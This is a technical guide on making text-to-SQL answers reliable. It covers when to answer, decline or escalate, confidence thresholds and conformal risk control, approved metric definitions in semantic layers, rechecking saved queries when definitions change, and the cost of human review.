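| **4. Tables and filters**, each matched to a part of the question, with stored values looked up | SQL reader, then someone who knows the business | A row in the shipments table means that the order has shipped |
| **5. Join test**, with both counts | SQL reader or automatic check | 3 joined rows but 2 different orders: fails |
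| **6. One case traced by hand** from the source rows to the result | Either reviewer | Order 1 has an amount of 100 but adds 200 to the total |
| **7. Anything confusing or missing** | Both reviewers | None |
| **8. Verdict and reason**: accept, reject or cannot tell | Each reviewer separately | Reject: 250 is above the limit because the query counts order 1 twice |

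## Deciding whether to answer, decline or send a query to a person

When a verifier rejects a query, a text-to-SQL system can decline to answer, ask the user what they meant, or pass the query to someone who knows SQL. Declining prevents some wrong answers but withholds some right ones, so the best policy depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Scoring a system that can decline

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. If a system gets $N$ questions, answers $R$ of them correctly and $W$ wrongly, and declines the rest, then

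$$\text{coverage} = \frac{R + W}{N}, \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \frac{R}{R + W}.$$

Either figure can mislead by itself. A system could reach 100% selective accuracy by answering one easy question and declining everything else. A single score can combine them by charging a penalty $X$ for each wrong answer:

$$U_X = \frac{R - X \cdot W}{N}$$

With a penalty of 2, one wrong answer cancels out two right ones, and a declined question scores zero. Alrashed and colleagues recommend reporting coverage and selective accuracy separately, because each company, and often each use within a company, needs its own penalty.

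Their error rates show how much the penalty matters. Suppose a system gets 1,000 questions and writes a correct query for 730, as the one in the Google study did. The company releases an answer only if direct critique, back-translation and synthetic execution all accept the query. Together, these checks accepted 36.4% of wrong queries and rejected 32.6% of correct ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
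|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 492 | 98 | 590 |
| Held back | 238 | 172 | 410 |

Coverage falls from 100% to 59%, while selective accuracy rises from 73% to 83%. The checks stop 172 wrong answers at the price of 238 right ones, so they improve the score only if

$$492 - 98X > 730 - 270X \quad\Rightarrow\quad X > \frac{238}{172} \approx 1.4.$$

The same calculation for other combinations of checks gives the following scores, in points per 1,000 questions.

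| Checks that must accept the query | Right | Wrong | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 730 | 270 | 460 | 190 | −620 |
| Direct critique | 685 | 209 | 476 | 267 | −360 |
| Synthetic execution | 607 | 161 | 446 | 285 | −198 |
| Critique and synthetic execution | 548 | 125 | 423 | 298 | −77 |
| All three | 492 | 98 | 394 | 296 | 2 |

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, only the lenient critique beats answering everything. With a penalty of 2, two checks do about as well as three. With a penalty of 5, even the strictest policy scores barely above zero, which is the score for declining every question. A company that considers the harm of a wrong figure ten times as great as the benefit of a right one should not release these answers without further review.

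Faulty reference queries make the checks look worse than they are. Synthetic execution has a corrected false rejection rate of 4.2% and a corrected false acceptance rate of 41.2%. Used alone, it would hold back 31 right queries and 159 wrong ones, so it would be worth using at any penalty above about 0.2. These figures still assume 730 right queries and 270 wrong ones, although some of the 270 would also turn out to be right. The best policy can therefore change once a company corrects its reference set.

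### Turning a confidence score into a decision

Some checks estimate the probability $p$ that a query is right. Answering is then worth $p - X(1-p)$ on average and declining is worth zero, so the system should answer if

$$p \ge \frac{X}{1+X}.$$

This is known as Chow's rule. It requires a probability of at least 50% for a penalty of 1, 80% for a penalty of 4 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Sending the query to a person adds a third option. Let $v$ be its average value, after allowing for the reviewer's mistakes and time. If $v$ is positive, the system should answer only if

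$$p \ge \frac{X+v}{1+X},$$

and otherwise send the query on. With a penalty of 4 and a $v$ of 0.5, the required probability rises from 80% to 90%. If review costs more than it is worth, $v$ is negative and the system should decline instead.

These rules work only if the probabilities are accurate. Song, Ward and colleagues tested such rules on questions about an intensive-care database in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026). They trained small classifiers to estimate from an agent's reasoning, queries and results how likely its answer was to be right. For GPT-4o-mini, answers with raw scores of 0.9 or more were right only 71% of the time, so the researchers corrected the scores using questions with known answers. They then applied Chow's rule to new questions.

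| Policy for GPT-4o-mini | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 84% | 48% |
| Penalty 1 | 38% | 73% |
| Penalty 4 | 17% | 86% |
| Penalty 9 | 3% | 95% |

With GPT-4o and a penalty of 1, coverage fell from 84% to 55% and selective accuracy rose from 54% to 69%. With a penalty of 9, the system declined almost all questions because only three had a corrected probability above 0.9.

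Both models are old, but a better model would not necessarily be easier to monitor. The classifier for GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.762, while the one for the much weaker Phi-4-mini had an AUROC of 0.921. Phi-4-mini's failures often came with visible execution errors, but GPT-4o's wrong attempts looked much like its right ones.

Richardson found a similar trade-off with the combined verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the system answered every question, 55% of the answers were wrong. A threshold aimed at a 30% error rate cut this to 24%, but the system then answered only 27% of the questions. No threshold based on agreement among repeated samples could reach that target.

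### Three reasons to stop

A user cannot tell from a low score alone what to do next, because different problems can cause it and each needs a different response. *LatentRefusal* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous questions, which have several valid readings, from unanswerable ones, which the database has no data for. A system may also write a wrong query for a clear, answerable question.

| Problem | Example | Response |
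|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | "Shipped late in 2023" could refer to the order date or the shipping date | Ask the user which they mean |
| The database lacks the information | The user asks which courier damaged the most parcels, but no table records damage | Decline and say what is missing |
| The query is probably wrong | The join counts split shipments twice | Try again, or send it to someone who reads SQL |

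A model can return a convincing number for a question the database can't answer. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks for the average attendance capacity of a set of shows. The database records attendance but not capacity. A model's query averaged attendance instead and returned 1326.4.

Their benchmark therefore also rewards a system for declining questions that it cannot answer. Each question scores

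$$
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{for a right answer,}\\
1 & \text{for declining an unanswerable question,}\\
0 & \text{for declining an answerable question,}\\
-c & \text{for any other answer,}
\end{cases}
$$

and the system's result is the average, as a percentage. The researchers set the penalty $c$ to 0, to 10 and to the number of questions in the test. With the last setting, one mistake makes the total negative even if everything else is right.

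Half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a system that declines everything scores 50%. With a penalty of 10, only two of the 56 results, from 14 methods on four datasets, beat that. One scored 51.4%, and the other scored 50.1% by answering a single question correctly and declining the rest. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the comparison still shows why a company that uses such a score should always report the score for declining everything.

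Declining early also helps. In the tests by Song and colleagues, GPT-4o answered a third of the unanswerable questions. It took an average of 3.35 steps when it invented an answer and 2.12 when it correctly declined.

### How well models notice a bad question

More recent models still miss many flawed questions unless the prompt tells them to check for flaws. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) took 1,800 questions from Spider and BIRD and made a flawed version of each, usually by rewriting the question and sometimes by altering the schema. They gave both versions to 16 models with three different prompts.

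| Prompt | Flaws detected | Original questions judged valid | Original questions that got a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 31.9% | Not asked | 98.8% |
| "The question may contain errors" | 67.2% | 82.6% | 90.3% |
| The question is flawed | 93.1% | 32.1% | 52.3% |

The strongest warning mostly made models report a flaw whether or not there was one. With that prompt, Qwen3.5-397B detected 96.8% of the flaws but wrote a query for only 0.4% of the original questions. Without a warning, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49.2% of the flaws. GPT-6.1 Sol detected 41.7% without a warning and 71.7% with the mild one.

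Ambiguity was by far the hardest problem to notice. These are the average detection rates with the mild warning:

| Flaw | Detected |
|---|---|
| It is unclear what the user wants | 19.3% |
| The wording is ambiguous | 24.2% |
| A necessary table or column is missing | 58.6% |
| A necessary condition is missing | 61.1% |
| The answer requires outside knowledge | 86.1% |
| The question conflicts with the schema | 92.3% |
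| The question contradicts itself | 97.2% |

When a model missed a flaw, it usually filled the gap with an assumption. For example, if someone asks for the "person with id 5" and the schema has no table of people, a model may pick the actor with id 5. Lin and colleagues found such assumptions in 72.6% of the 8,000 failures they analysed.

False alarms matter more in daily use than in this test, where half of the questions were flawed. If only 50 of a company's 1,000 questions were flawed, a model with the average rates for the mild warning would flag about 34 of them, along with 165 of the 950 sound ones, so roughly five in six warnings would be false. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 70.6% of the flaws and judged 99.0% of the original questions valid. At those rates, about four in five warnings would be right. Some apparent false alarms may be justified, because Spider and BIRD already contain ambiguous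 questions. Real users' questions may also be vague in ways that the constructed flaws do not cover.

### When to ask the user

Fixed rules can find some of the ambiguity that models miss. The system in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* looks up the user's words in the company's list of metrics before it calls a model. "Gross revenue" matches one metric, so the system continues, but "revenue" matches two, so it asks which one the user means. It declines if the requested period is outside the data, if a filter value is not on a fixed list, or if a concept matches no metric or column. This works only for terms someone has listed, so the system would miss the two readings of "shipped late in 2023" unless the list included both dates.

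Asking the user makes sense when they can settle the meaning by answering a short question in plain language, such as "Do you mean orders placed in 2023 or orders shipped in 2023?" If the original question has only two or three possible meanings, the system can also show a labelled result for each. Alrashed and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks reward both approaches, because an ambiguous question is answerable once its meaning is clear.

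If every reading of the question returns the same figure, there is little need to interrupt someone who wants it once. Asking matters more for a recurring report, because the readings can give different figures next month. A question about a company rule should go to the metric's owner, since managers who each choose their own definition of revenue will get totals that don't match.

Asking the user does not help if the question is clear and the join is wrong. A sales manager cannot say whether `order_id` is unique in the shipments table. Rephrasing the question might lead the model to write a better query, but the manager could not tell whether it had. The system should send the query to someone who reads SQL, with the reason it was stopped.

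### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a confidence threshold from examples, with a limit on how often the system will give a wrong answer. It does not require the scores to be accurate probabilities. Liu and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Collect $n$ calibration questions and a way to label the system's answer to each as right or wrong.
2. Score each question by self-consistency: have the model write 50 queries, answer with the most common result, and use its share of the queries as the score.
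3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers $k$ that the system would give if it answered only the questions at or above it. A declined question counts as no error.
4. For a target risk $\alpha$, choose the lowest threshold that satisfies the condition below. If none does, decline everything.
5. Answer a new question only if its score reaches the threshold.

The condition in step 4 simplifies to

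$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 200 calibration questions and a target of 10%, the system may give at most 19 wrong answers. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next answer is wrong. It also means that small calibration sets cannot support strict targets. A 1% target requires at least 99 questions, and with exactly 99 the system cannot give any wrong answers.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If a system answers half of its questions, it can meet a 10% target even when 20% of its answers are wrong. The three-verifier policy from the start of this section gives 98 wrong answers, which is 9.8% of the 1,000 questions but 17% of the 590 answers that users see. To guarantee the accuracy of the answers users receive, a company has to control selective accuracy instead.

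The limit also holds only on average, over many possible sets of calibration questions and new questions. A particular calibration set can give a threshold that is too low. A system that meets the target overall may also do much worse on finance questions than on sales questions.

The method also assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Formally, the two sets must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. This assumption fails if a new department starts using the system, and the threshold no longer applies if the company changes the model. Liu and colleagues set thresholds on nine databases and tested them on ten others, where the guarantee does not apply. The average risk stayed between 8.9% and 11.0%, judged by the same kind of labels used for calibration. All 19 databases come from one public benchmark, so a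 new department's data could differ more from the calibration data.

### Stopping when the choice of tables looks doubtful

*Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RTS, a system that can stop before it writes any SQL. RTS looks for errors while a model is still listing the tables and columns a question needs.

The model writes this list one word fragment at a time. The researchers compared wrong lists with the right ones and found that over 90% of the wrong lists contained only one or two error points, where the model departed from the right list. The model's own probabilities didn't reveal these points, because they were close to 1 whether the fragment was right or wrong. RTS therefore uses small classifiers that read the model's internal activity and predict whether the next fragment is an error point. A conformal method sets the threshold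 for each classifier, and RTS combines the five best. In the main tests, the theoretical limit on the chance of missing an error point was 20%, again assuming that new questions resemble the earlier ones.

When RTS suspects an error, it can decline, have a second model judge whether the table is relevant, or ask the user to confirm it. These are the results on BIRD, with a small open model choosing the tables:

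| Response to a suspected error | Table lists that were right | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | None |
| Decline | 98.9% of those not declined | 31.9% declined |
| Let a second model decide | 90.8% of those not declined | 13.1% declined |
| Ask the user | 96.9% | 32.6% led to a question |

Asking users preserves coverage, but it interrupts them on about a third of their questions, including 13.7% for which the model would have chosen correctly unaided. The last row also includes doubts about columns, so it is not fully comparable with the others. It also assumes that users answer correctly. In a separate test, ten students who had never used SQL helped RTS find the right tables for 96.2% of questions, compared with 98.3% for ten who knew SQL. On difficult questions, the beginners' accuracy at confirming columns fell to 89%.

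Choosing the right tables does not ensure a right answer. One small model reached 64.7% execution accuracy on BIRD with help from users, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method using the same model. When given exactly the right tables and columns, it reached 66.2%. More than a third of the queries were still wrong by this measure, so queries also need checking after they are written. RTS needs access to the model's internal activity, which suppliers of closed models generally do not provide.

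### What happens when the labels are wrong

Conformal methods treat the calibration labels as correct. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the labels are wrong. They set thresholds for a 10% risk and labelled an answer as right if it returned the same result as the reference query on Spider's own database. They then recalculated the risk for two specialised models using the verdicts of the two SQL experts who had judged the models' answers to reworded Spider questions.

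| How the answers were judged | XiYanSQL-32B | Kwai-AutoSQL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Match on Spider's own database | 9.9% wrong | 9.8% wrong |
| Match on a distilled test suite | 13.0% wrong | 20.3% wrong |
| Two SQL experts | 20.0% wrong | 17.2% wrong |

These figures are shares of all questions, including those the system declined. Both systems met the target when judged by the labels used to set the thresholds. According to the experts, the true risk was about twice the target for one and 1.7 times the target for the other.

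Labels can be wrong in two ways, with opposite effects:

$$\text{true risk} = \text{labelled risk} + \text{wrong answers labelled right} - \text{right answers labelled wrong}$$

Each term counts only the answers that the system gives, as a share of all questions.

A wrong answer is labelled "right" if it happens to match the reference on one database, or if the reference contains the same mistake. For example, one reference query looks for students who have both cats and dogs by comparing first names, so it can confuse two students who share a name. A generated query that does the same will match it on every database. Calibration then undercounts errors and sets the threshold too low.

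Faulty reference queries can also make right answers look wrong. One question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case and finds nothing, so a model's query that finds the number is labelled wrong. Labels like this make the threshold stricter than necessary. The researchers estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a faulty reference query. Wrong answers labelled right were more common than right answers labelled wrong, by about 10 percentage points for XiYanSQL and 7 for Kwai-AutoSQL.

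Stricter automatic labels did not bring the expert-judged risk down to the target. The risk fell by only 1.4 to 4.6 points when the researchers used the distilled test suite both to group the queries and to set the thresholds. Like the less strict labels, the suite had accepted answers that the experts judged wrong.

The experts checked only two models on one benchmark, so another company's gap could be larger or smaller. To measure its own gap, a company can have experts judge a random sample of the system's answers without seeing the labels. If wrong answers labelled correct make up 5% of all questions, a threshold set for 5% risk should keep the true risk to about 10%. For XiYanSQL, such errors alone would have used up the 10% limit, and the only remedy would have been to relabel the calibration answers before setting a threshold.

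## Reusing approved definitions and rechecking queries when they change

The checks described so far cover one query at a time, so the meaning of revenue has to be checked again for each new question about it. A company can instead approve the definition once and have software build every revenue query from it. If 10,000 questions a month draw on 40 metrics, people then review 40 definitions instead of 10,000 queries. But a mistake in a definition affects every query built from it. If 5% of the questions rely on a wrong definition, they produce 500 wrong answers a month, and comparing those answers won't expose the mistake because they all agree.

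### From an approved definition to SQL

A semantic layer stores approved metric definitions, and its compiler, an ordinary program without a language model, turns them into SQL. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, explains that this splits the task in two. The model matches the question to approved concepts, and the software writes the query. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) shows what an entry contains: a business name, a description for the model to read, and the exact expression for the compiler to use. Entries for the shop might look like this:

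```yaml
metrics:
  - name: shipped_order_value
    description: Total amount of orders with at least one shipment, each order counted once
    table: orders
    expr: SUM(amount)
    filter: order_id IN (SELECT order_id FROM shipments)
  - name: parcel_count
    description: Number of parcels sent
    table: shipments
    expr: COUNT(*)
```

Suppose the manager asks, "What is the total value of the orders we have shipped, and how many parcels did we send?"

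1. The model reads the names and descriptions and returns two names, `shipped_order_value` and `parcel_count`. It writes no SQL.
2. The compiler looks up both names. If the model had made one up, the compiler would return an error.
3. The compiler sees that one metric counts orders and the other counts parcels, so it calculates each separately and then puts the two results side by side.

```sql
SELECT v.shipped_order_value, p.parcel_count
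FROM (SELECT SUM(amount) AS shipped_order_value
      FROM orders
      WHERE order_id IN (SELECT order_id FROM shipments)) AS v
CROSS JOIN
     (SELECT COUNT(*) AS parcel_count
      FROM shipments) AS p;
```

| shipped_order_value | parcel_count |
|---|---|
| 150 | 3 |

A model that joined the two tables first and took both figures from the joined rows would have returned 250 and 3.

*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* applies the same idea to an insurance database, where one table links people to policies and a code shows whether a person holds the policy or sold it. For a question about policies "sold by agent 2", the model picks the approved link for selling, and the compiler adds the filter for the code `AG`. The model cannot omit that filter because it never writes filters or joins.

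A simpler option is to write the same rules in a document and include it in the model's prompt. The model can still fail to follow them, as Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) point out in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, a study from the semantic-layer vendor Cube.

### Reusing whole queries

A company can also approve complete queries and reuse them. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (2026) describes a bank whose executives send questions to its database administrators, who inspect every generated query. More than half of the questions would have matched the pattern of an earlier one, so the administrators could have started from a query they had already checked. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a similar practice at OpenAI, which noticed staff repeating the same analyses, such as weekly business reports, and packaged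 them as reusable instructions.

*MEM-SQL* (2026) stores a verified query as a template. The tables, joins and filter structure stay fixed, while blanks replace the values, sort direction, grouping and aggregate function. Filling in another year or region is fairly safe, but changing the aggregate is not. Suppose the shop has approved a query that joins orders to shipments and correctly returns 100 as the largest shipped order, using `MAX(amount)`. If `SUM` later fills the same blank, the query returns 250, which is too high because the join repeats an order for each of its shipments. The person who approves a template should also approve what may go in each blank.

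Giving a model a large collection of old queries is a poor substitute for either method. Anthropic (2026) let its data agent search thousands of files of past SQL and confirmed that the agent read them before every answer. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, even though the files contained the answer to about 80% of the questions the agent got wrong. LinkedIn and Intel gained far more from example queries. Their systems put a few selected examples in the prompt, while Anthropic's agent had to find the relevant queries itself and probably already had good written guidance.

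### What approval does not cover

The compiler builds a correct query for whichever metric the model picks, even the wrong one. In the insurance system, one approved route from a policy to its premium ran through the policy's coverage and another through its location. The model had to choose, and the compiler would have accepted either. MotherDuck's *Trust the agents you build on your data* (2026) describes an agent that calculated "net realized contribution" from direct sales alone, leaving out wholesale, and reported about 60% of the right figure. That agent wrote its own SQL, but a semantic layer with separate metrics for direct sales and all sales would allow the same mistake.

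Showing the chosen metric and its definition beside the answer gives the user a chance to notice if the metric is the wrong one. Snowflake's product shows how it interpreted the question, for example by restating a question about Christmas Day with the year added. Anthropic's agent adds a footer with the type of source, the age of the data and the owner's name.

Some questions have no approved definition. *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026), a test by the semantic-layer vendor dbt Labs, used 11 questions about an insurance database. Three of them needed joins that the semantic layer could not express, according to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*. The layer answered none of the three, while GPT-5.3 Codex, writing SQL directly, got them right every time. A company can let the model write its own SQL for such questions if it labels the result as unapproved and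 applies the checks from the earlier sections.

Ganz and Perigaud write that the layer never silently returns wrong data. This is true when the layer rejects a question, but not when a model selects the wrong metric.

A model can also invent a metric if it has the approved definitions but writes the SQL itself. Pillai asked for a "year-over-year change" that had no approved definition. Claude Opus 4.8 should have declined, but in all three runs it wrote its own growth formula. Pillai's program could enforce required filters because it had a list of them, but it had no list of the metrics a model might invent.

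An approved definition can be wrong or misleading. In an example from Snowflake, a metric called `avg_forecast_error` has "forecast accuracy" as a synonym. The formula is the average gap between forecast and actual revenue, so a lower value means a better forecast. Snowflake's product correctly sorted the values from lowest to highest. A model that took the synonym literally and sorted from highest to lowest would put the worst forecast first, even though the formula was approved.

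Writing definitions by hand takes time, and Lian, Li and colleagues say in *CoeusBI* that hand-built layers adapt poorly when schemas change. Their system at the Chinese technology company Baidu generates views, which are saved queries that users can treat as tables, so that most questions no longer need a join. Anthropic tried having a model write metric definitions from raw tables and query logs. The definitions looked plausible but repeated the ambiguities Anthropic wanted to remove, and they produced worse results than a smaller set written by people. Anthropic now lets the model draft documentation but makes a person responsible for each definition.

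### How much written definitions improve accuracy

Most published tests come from companies that sell semantic layers, databases or models. The table marks these as vendor tests. "Before" refers to the result on the same task without the addition in the second column.

| Test | What was added | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumiantsau and Fokeev (vendor), 99 retail questions | Written guide of about 2,200 tokens | Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
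| Same | Same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| Same | Same | GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |
| MotherDuck (vendor), 40 questions about an invented company | 450-line guide | Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 73% |
| Ganz and Perigaud (vendor), 11 questions, 20 runs each | Compiled semantic layer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Same | Same | GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.1% | 100% |
| Pillai, 82 questions modelled on car dealers' reports | Definitions in the prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 50.0% |
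| Same | Also access rules, approved joins, date rules and automatic checks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 95.1% |

The Cube study varied only the guide and had an AI judge compare each result with a reference. Some of the guide's rules prevent very large errors. For example, the inventory table holds daily snapshots, so adding up all its rows gives about 1,000 times the real stock. With Claude Opus 4.7, the guide corrected 22 answers but introduced errors in 5 others. Rumiantsau and Fokeev deliberately included questions that depend on conventions like the daily snapshots, so a company with tidier data should expect a smaller gain. Even with the guide, nearly a third of the answers were wrong.

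In the dbt Labs test, improving the tables raised scores more than switching from direct SQL to the semantic layer did. Both models scored 64.5% with direct SQL on the original tables. Ganz and Perigaud had a model build three extra tables, which raised those scores to 90.0% and 84.1%. Switching to the semantic layer on the improved tables added 8.2 and 15.9 points. The model built the extra tables to answer the 11 test questions, so the final scores probably overstate accuracy on new questions. The test is also too small and too easy to separate good systems. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026), a rival vendor's test, reports 220 correct answers out of 220 without hand-written definitions.

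*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* reports a larger test on the same insurance data. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each of 38 questions three times with the compiler and three times by writing SQL from the schema alone. It was right every time on 37 questions with the compiler and on 21 without it. Over 114 runs each, the compiled system refused once and gave no wrong answers, while direct SQL gave at least 29 wrong answers. The developer built the compiler while looking at these questions, and removed six others after seeing the systems' output. With those six included, the compiled system was right every time on 38 of 44 questions, and direct SQL on 22.

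Pillai's last row does not isolate the effect of automatic checks, because only the full system received the access rules, approved joins and date rules. Anthropic's results, also from a vendor, have a similar problem. Its agent scored at most 21% without written instructions and over 95% with them. But the instructions explain the data and also direct the agent to the semantic layer first, so either the explanations or the use of that layer could account for much of the gain.

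### A refund that changes last month's revenue

Approved definitions change, and queries written for the old version may stay in reports and dashboards. In the refund example from Zhu and colleagues, a customer pays 100 in January and gets a refund of 20 in February. The two definitions differ only in whether the refund reduces February's revenue or January's, so the old query can still return the right number, such as the total of 80 for both months.

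| Data | January revenue, refunds counted when paid | January revenue, refunds counted against the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of 100, no refund yet | 100 | 100 |
| Sale of 100, February refund of 20 | 100 | 80 |

Suppose the company switches from the first definition to the second before any such refund exists. The old query, which subtracts refunds dated in January, returns 100. That is also correct under the new definition, so comparing results on current data shows no difference. The query becomes wrong when someone enters the February refund, perhaps weeks after the company finished reviewing the change.

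A test on invented data can include that refund from the start. The tester also has to know which definition the user wants. If someone asks for January revenue as the company originally reported it, the old definition and query are still right.

### Testing old queries against new definitions

In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They wrote 32 pairs of old and new definitions. In 26 pairs the rule changed, for example on refunds, tax or the date of an exchange rate. In the other six, only the documentation or an unrelated metric changed. Two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 12B, each wrote one query for the old definition and one for the new. The researchers compared each query with its own definition, and each old query also with the new definition, which gives

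$$32 \times 2 \times 3 = 192$$

pairs of a query and a definition. A separate program calculated the right figure on hundreds of small invented ledgers. As an earlier section reported, 144 pairs did not conform, and 63 of those still gave the right figure on the current data. Another 36 pairs agreed on every ledger, and 12 remained unresolved.

The researchers then limited each test to eight ledgers, including the current data, and compared two ways of choosing them. A general order took valid ledgers without regard to the definition. A guided order gave priority to ledgers that would expose a particular mistake, such as a ledger with a refund in a later month than its sale. The table shows how many of the 144 mismatches each order found after a given number of ledgers.

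| Ledgers run | General order | Guided order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (current data) | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 99 | 118 |
| 4 | 113 | 129 |
| 8 | 127 | 137 |

The gap of 10 mismatches is 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 13.6. It came from only seven of the 32 definition pairs, all of which favoured the guided order. If each of the seven had been equally likely to favour either order, the chance of such a one-sided result would be

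$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 \approx 0.016.$$

Ledgers chosen by the new definition alone also revealed 137 mismatches. In an earlier pilot, the guided order revealed 101 of 104 mismatches with or without the old definition. A company that has lost track of its old definition can therefore still test old queries against the new one.

The change of definition caused only some of the mismatches. Of the 64 old queries, 56 did not conform to the new definition, but neither did 88 of the other 128 pairs, in which each query was checked against the definition its model had received. The most common mistake in the pilot was to subtract total refunds from total sales without allowing for a month with no refunds. In such a month, `SUM` returns `NULL` for refunds, the subtraction also gives `NULL`, and an outer `COALESCE` turns it into zero, so January revenue would appear as 0 instead of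 100.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a leading model's queries would fail, because both models were small, the researchers invented the test material, and every query returned a single amount of money. Testing on eight ledgers in the guided order missed seven mismatches, so a query that passes may still be wrong. Four of the seven appeared only on ledgers outside the pool of 81 available for the tests.

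### When to check again

Rechecking everything after every change would cancel much of the saving from approved definitions. Zhu and colleagues allow a company to reuse an earlier check only if it has a complete record of what the check depended on and none of it has changed. If $D(q)$ is the set of things that the last check of query $q$ depended on, and $C$ is the set of things that have changed since then, the rule is

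$$\text{recheck } q \text{ if } D(q) \cap C \ne \varnothing \text{ or if } D(q) \text{ is unknown.}$$

For a saved query $q$, $D(q)$ includes the metric definition, the tables and columns the query uses, the database software and any assumption about the data. For example, the shop's joined query needs a new check once the warehouse starts splitting orders, even if nobody has changed the SQL, the schema or the definition of revenue.

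Switching to a new language model leaves saved queries unchanged but can change every query the system writes afterward. On the improved insurance tables, GPT-5.2 scored 68% with direct SQL and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 84.1%. Larger models don't always score higher. Before Ganz and Perigaud added those tables, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 87% on questions the semantic layer covered, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.5% to 100%.

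New tables also affect the two cases differently. A saved query ignores a table that it does not mention, but a model may choose that table by mistake. In *EvoSchema* (2026), adding tables cut one model's F1 score for choosing the right tables from 0.90 to 0.58, while adding columns left it at 0.90. Applying the rule to common changes gives the following triggers:

| Change | Saved queries | System that writes new queries |
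|---|---|---|
| Metric definition | Recheck all that use the metric, on invented data | Rerun the tests for that metric |
| Wording of documentation only | No recheck | Rerun the tests for that subject, because the model reads the text |
| Column renamed, or table split or merged | Recheck all that use it | Rerun the tests that use it |
| New table | Recheck only if records move into it | Rerun the tests for that subject |
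| Assumption about the data, such as one parcel per order | Recheck all that rely on it | Rerun the tests that rely on it |
| Model or general instructions | No recheck | Rerun the full reference set and reset any confidence threshold |
| Database software | Recheck all | Rerun the full reference set |

When a definition changes, its owner has to update the reference queries before anyone reruns the tests. Otherwise a system that follows the new rule will fail, and one that follows the old rule will pass.

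Tables and definitions change often enough that software should start these tests. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, write that Anthropic's can change several times a day, and that an agent with outdated instructions confidently gives wrong answers. Before the company maintained its instructions systematically, the agent's test accuracy fell from about 95% to 65% in a month. Anthropic now keeps the instructions and the code that builds its tables in one place, and changing that code automatically reruns the tests that depend on it. About 90% of changes to its data models now include an update to the instructions.

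The team should look at each test that has gone from right to wrong, as well as the average score. With 40 tests, a fall from 95% to 65% means 12 more failures, which is easy to notice. A broken revenue definition might affect only two tests and lower the score from 95% to 90%, which looks like ordinary variation between runs.

Some changes never reach the record, for example when a sales team starts using an old status code in a new way. Anthropic compares its most important figures with an approved dashboard every day to catch such cases. Peng and Zhao also track the share of questions the agent answers using approved definitions. When that share falls in one subject, it almost always means the instructions are out of date or staff have begun asking questions that no definition covers.

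## What checking costs and how far it limits deployment

Approved definitions reduce how much people have to review, but people still need to check queries that a model writes from scratch. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* lists operating cost, along with privacy and reliability, as critical to whether companies adopt these systems. A company can estimate that cost before launch, and much of it is likely to be staff time.

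### A cost model

Suppose that staff ask $N$ questions a month. A share $h$ of the queries goes to a reviewer, who spends $t$ minutes on each, costs $w$ an hour and catches a share $r$ of the wrong ones. Computing costs $c$ per question, and each wrong answer that reaches a user costs $L$ on average. The total is

$$C = N\left(c + \frac{h\,t\,w}{60}\right) + L\left(E_{\text{unreviewed}} + (1-r)\,E_{\text{reviewed}}\right)$$

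where $E_{\text{unreviewed}}$ is the number of wrong queries released without review and $E_{\text{reviewed}}$ is the number that reviewers see.

Requiring three automatic checks, as described earlier, holds back 410 of 1,000 queries and releases the other 590, of which 98 give wrong answers. The table compares ways of adding human review, assuming that reviewers catch 60% of wrong queries, discard those without fixing them, and approve every correct query.

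| Policy, per 1,000 questions | Review hours at 2 minutes each | Review hours at 15 minutes each | Wrong answers users get | Right answers users get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 0 | 270 | 730 |
| Decline the 410 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 492 |
| Review the 410, release the rest | 14 | 103 | 167 | 730 |
| Review all 1,000 | 33 | 250 | 108 | 730 |
| Decline the 410, review the rest | 20 | 148 | 39 | 492 |

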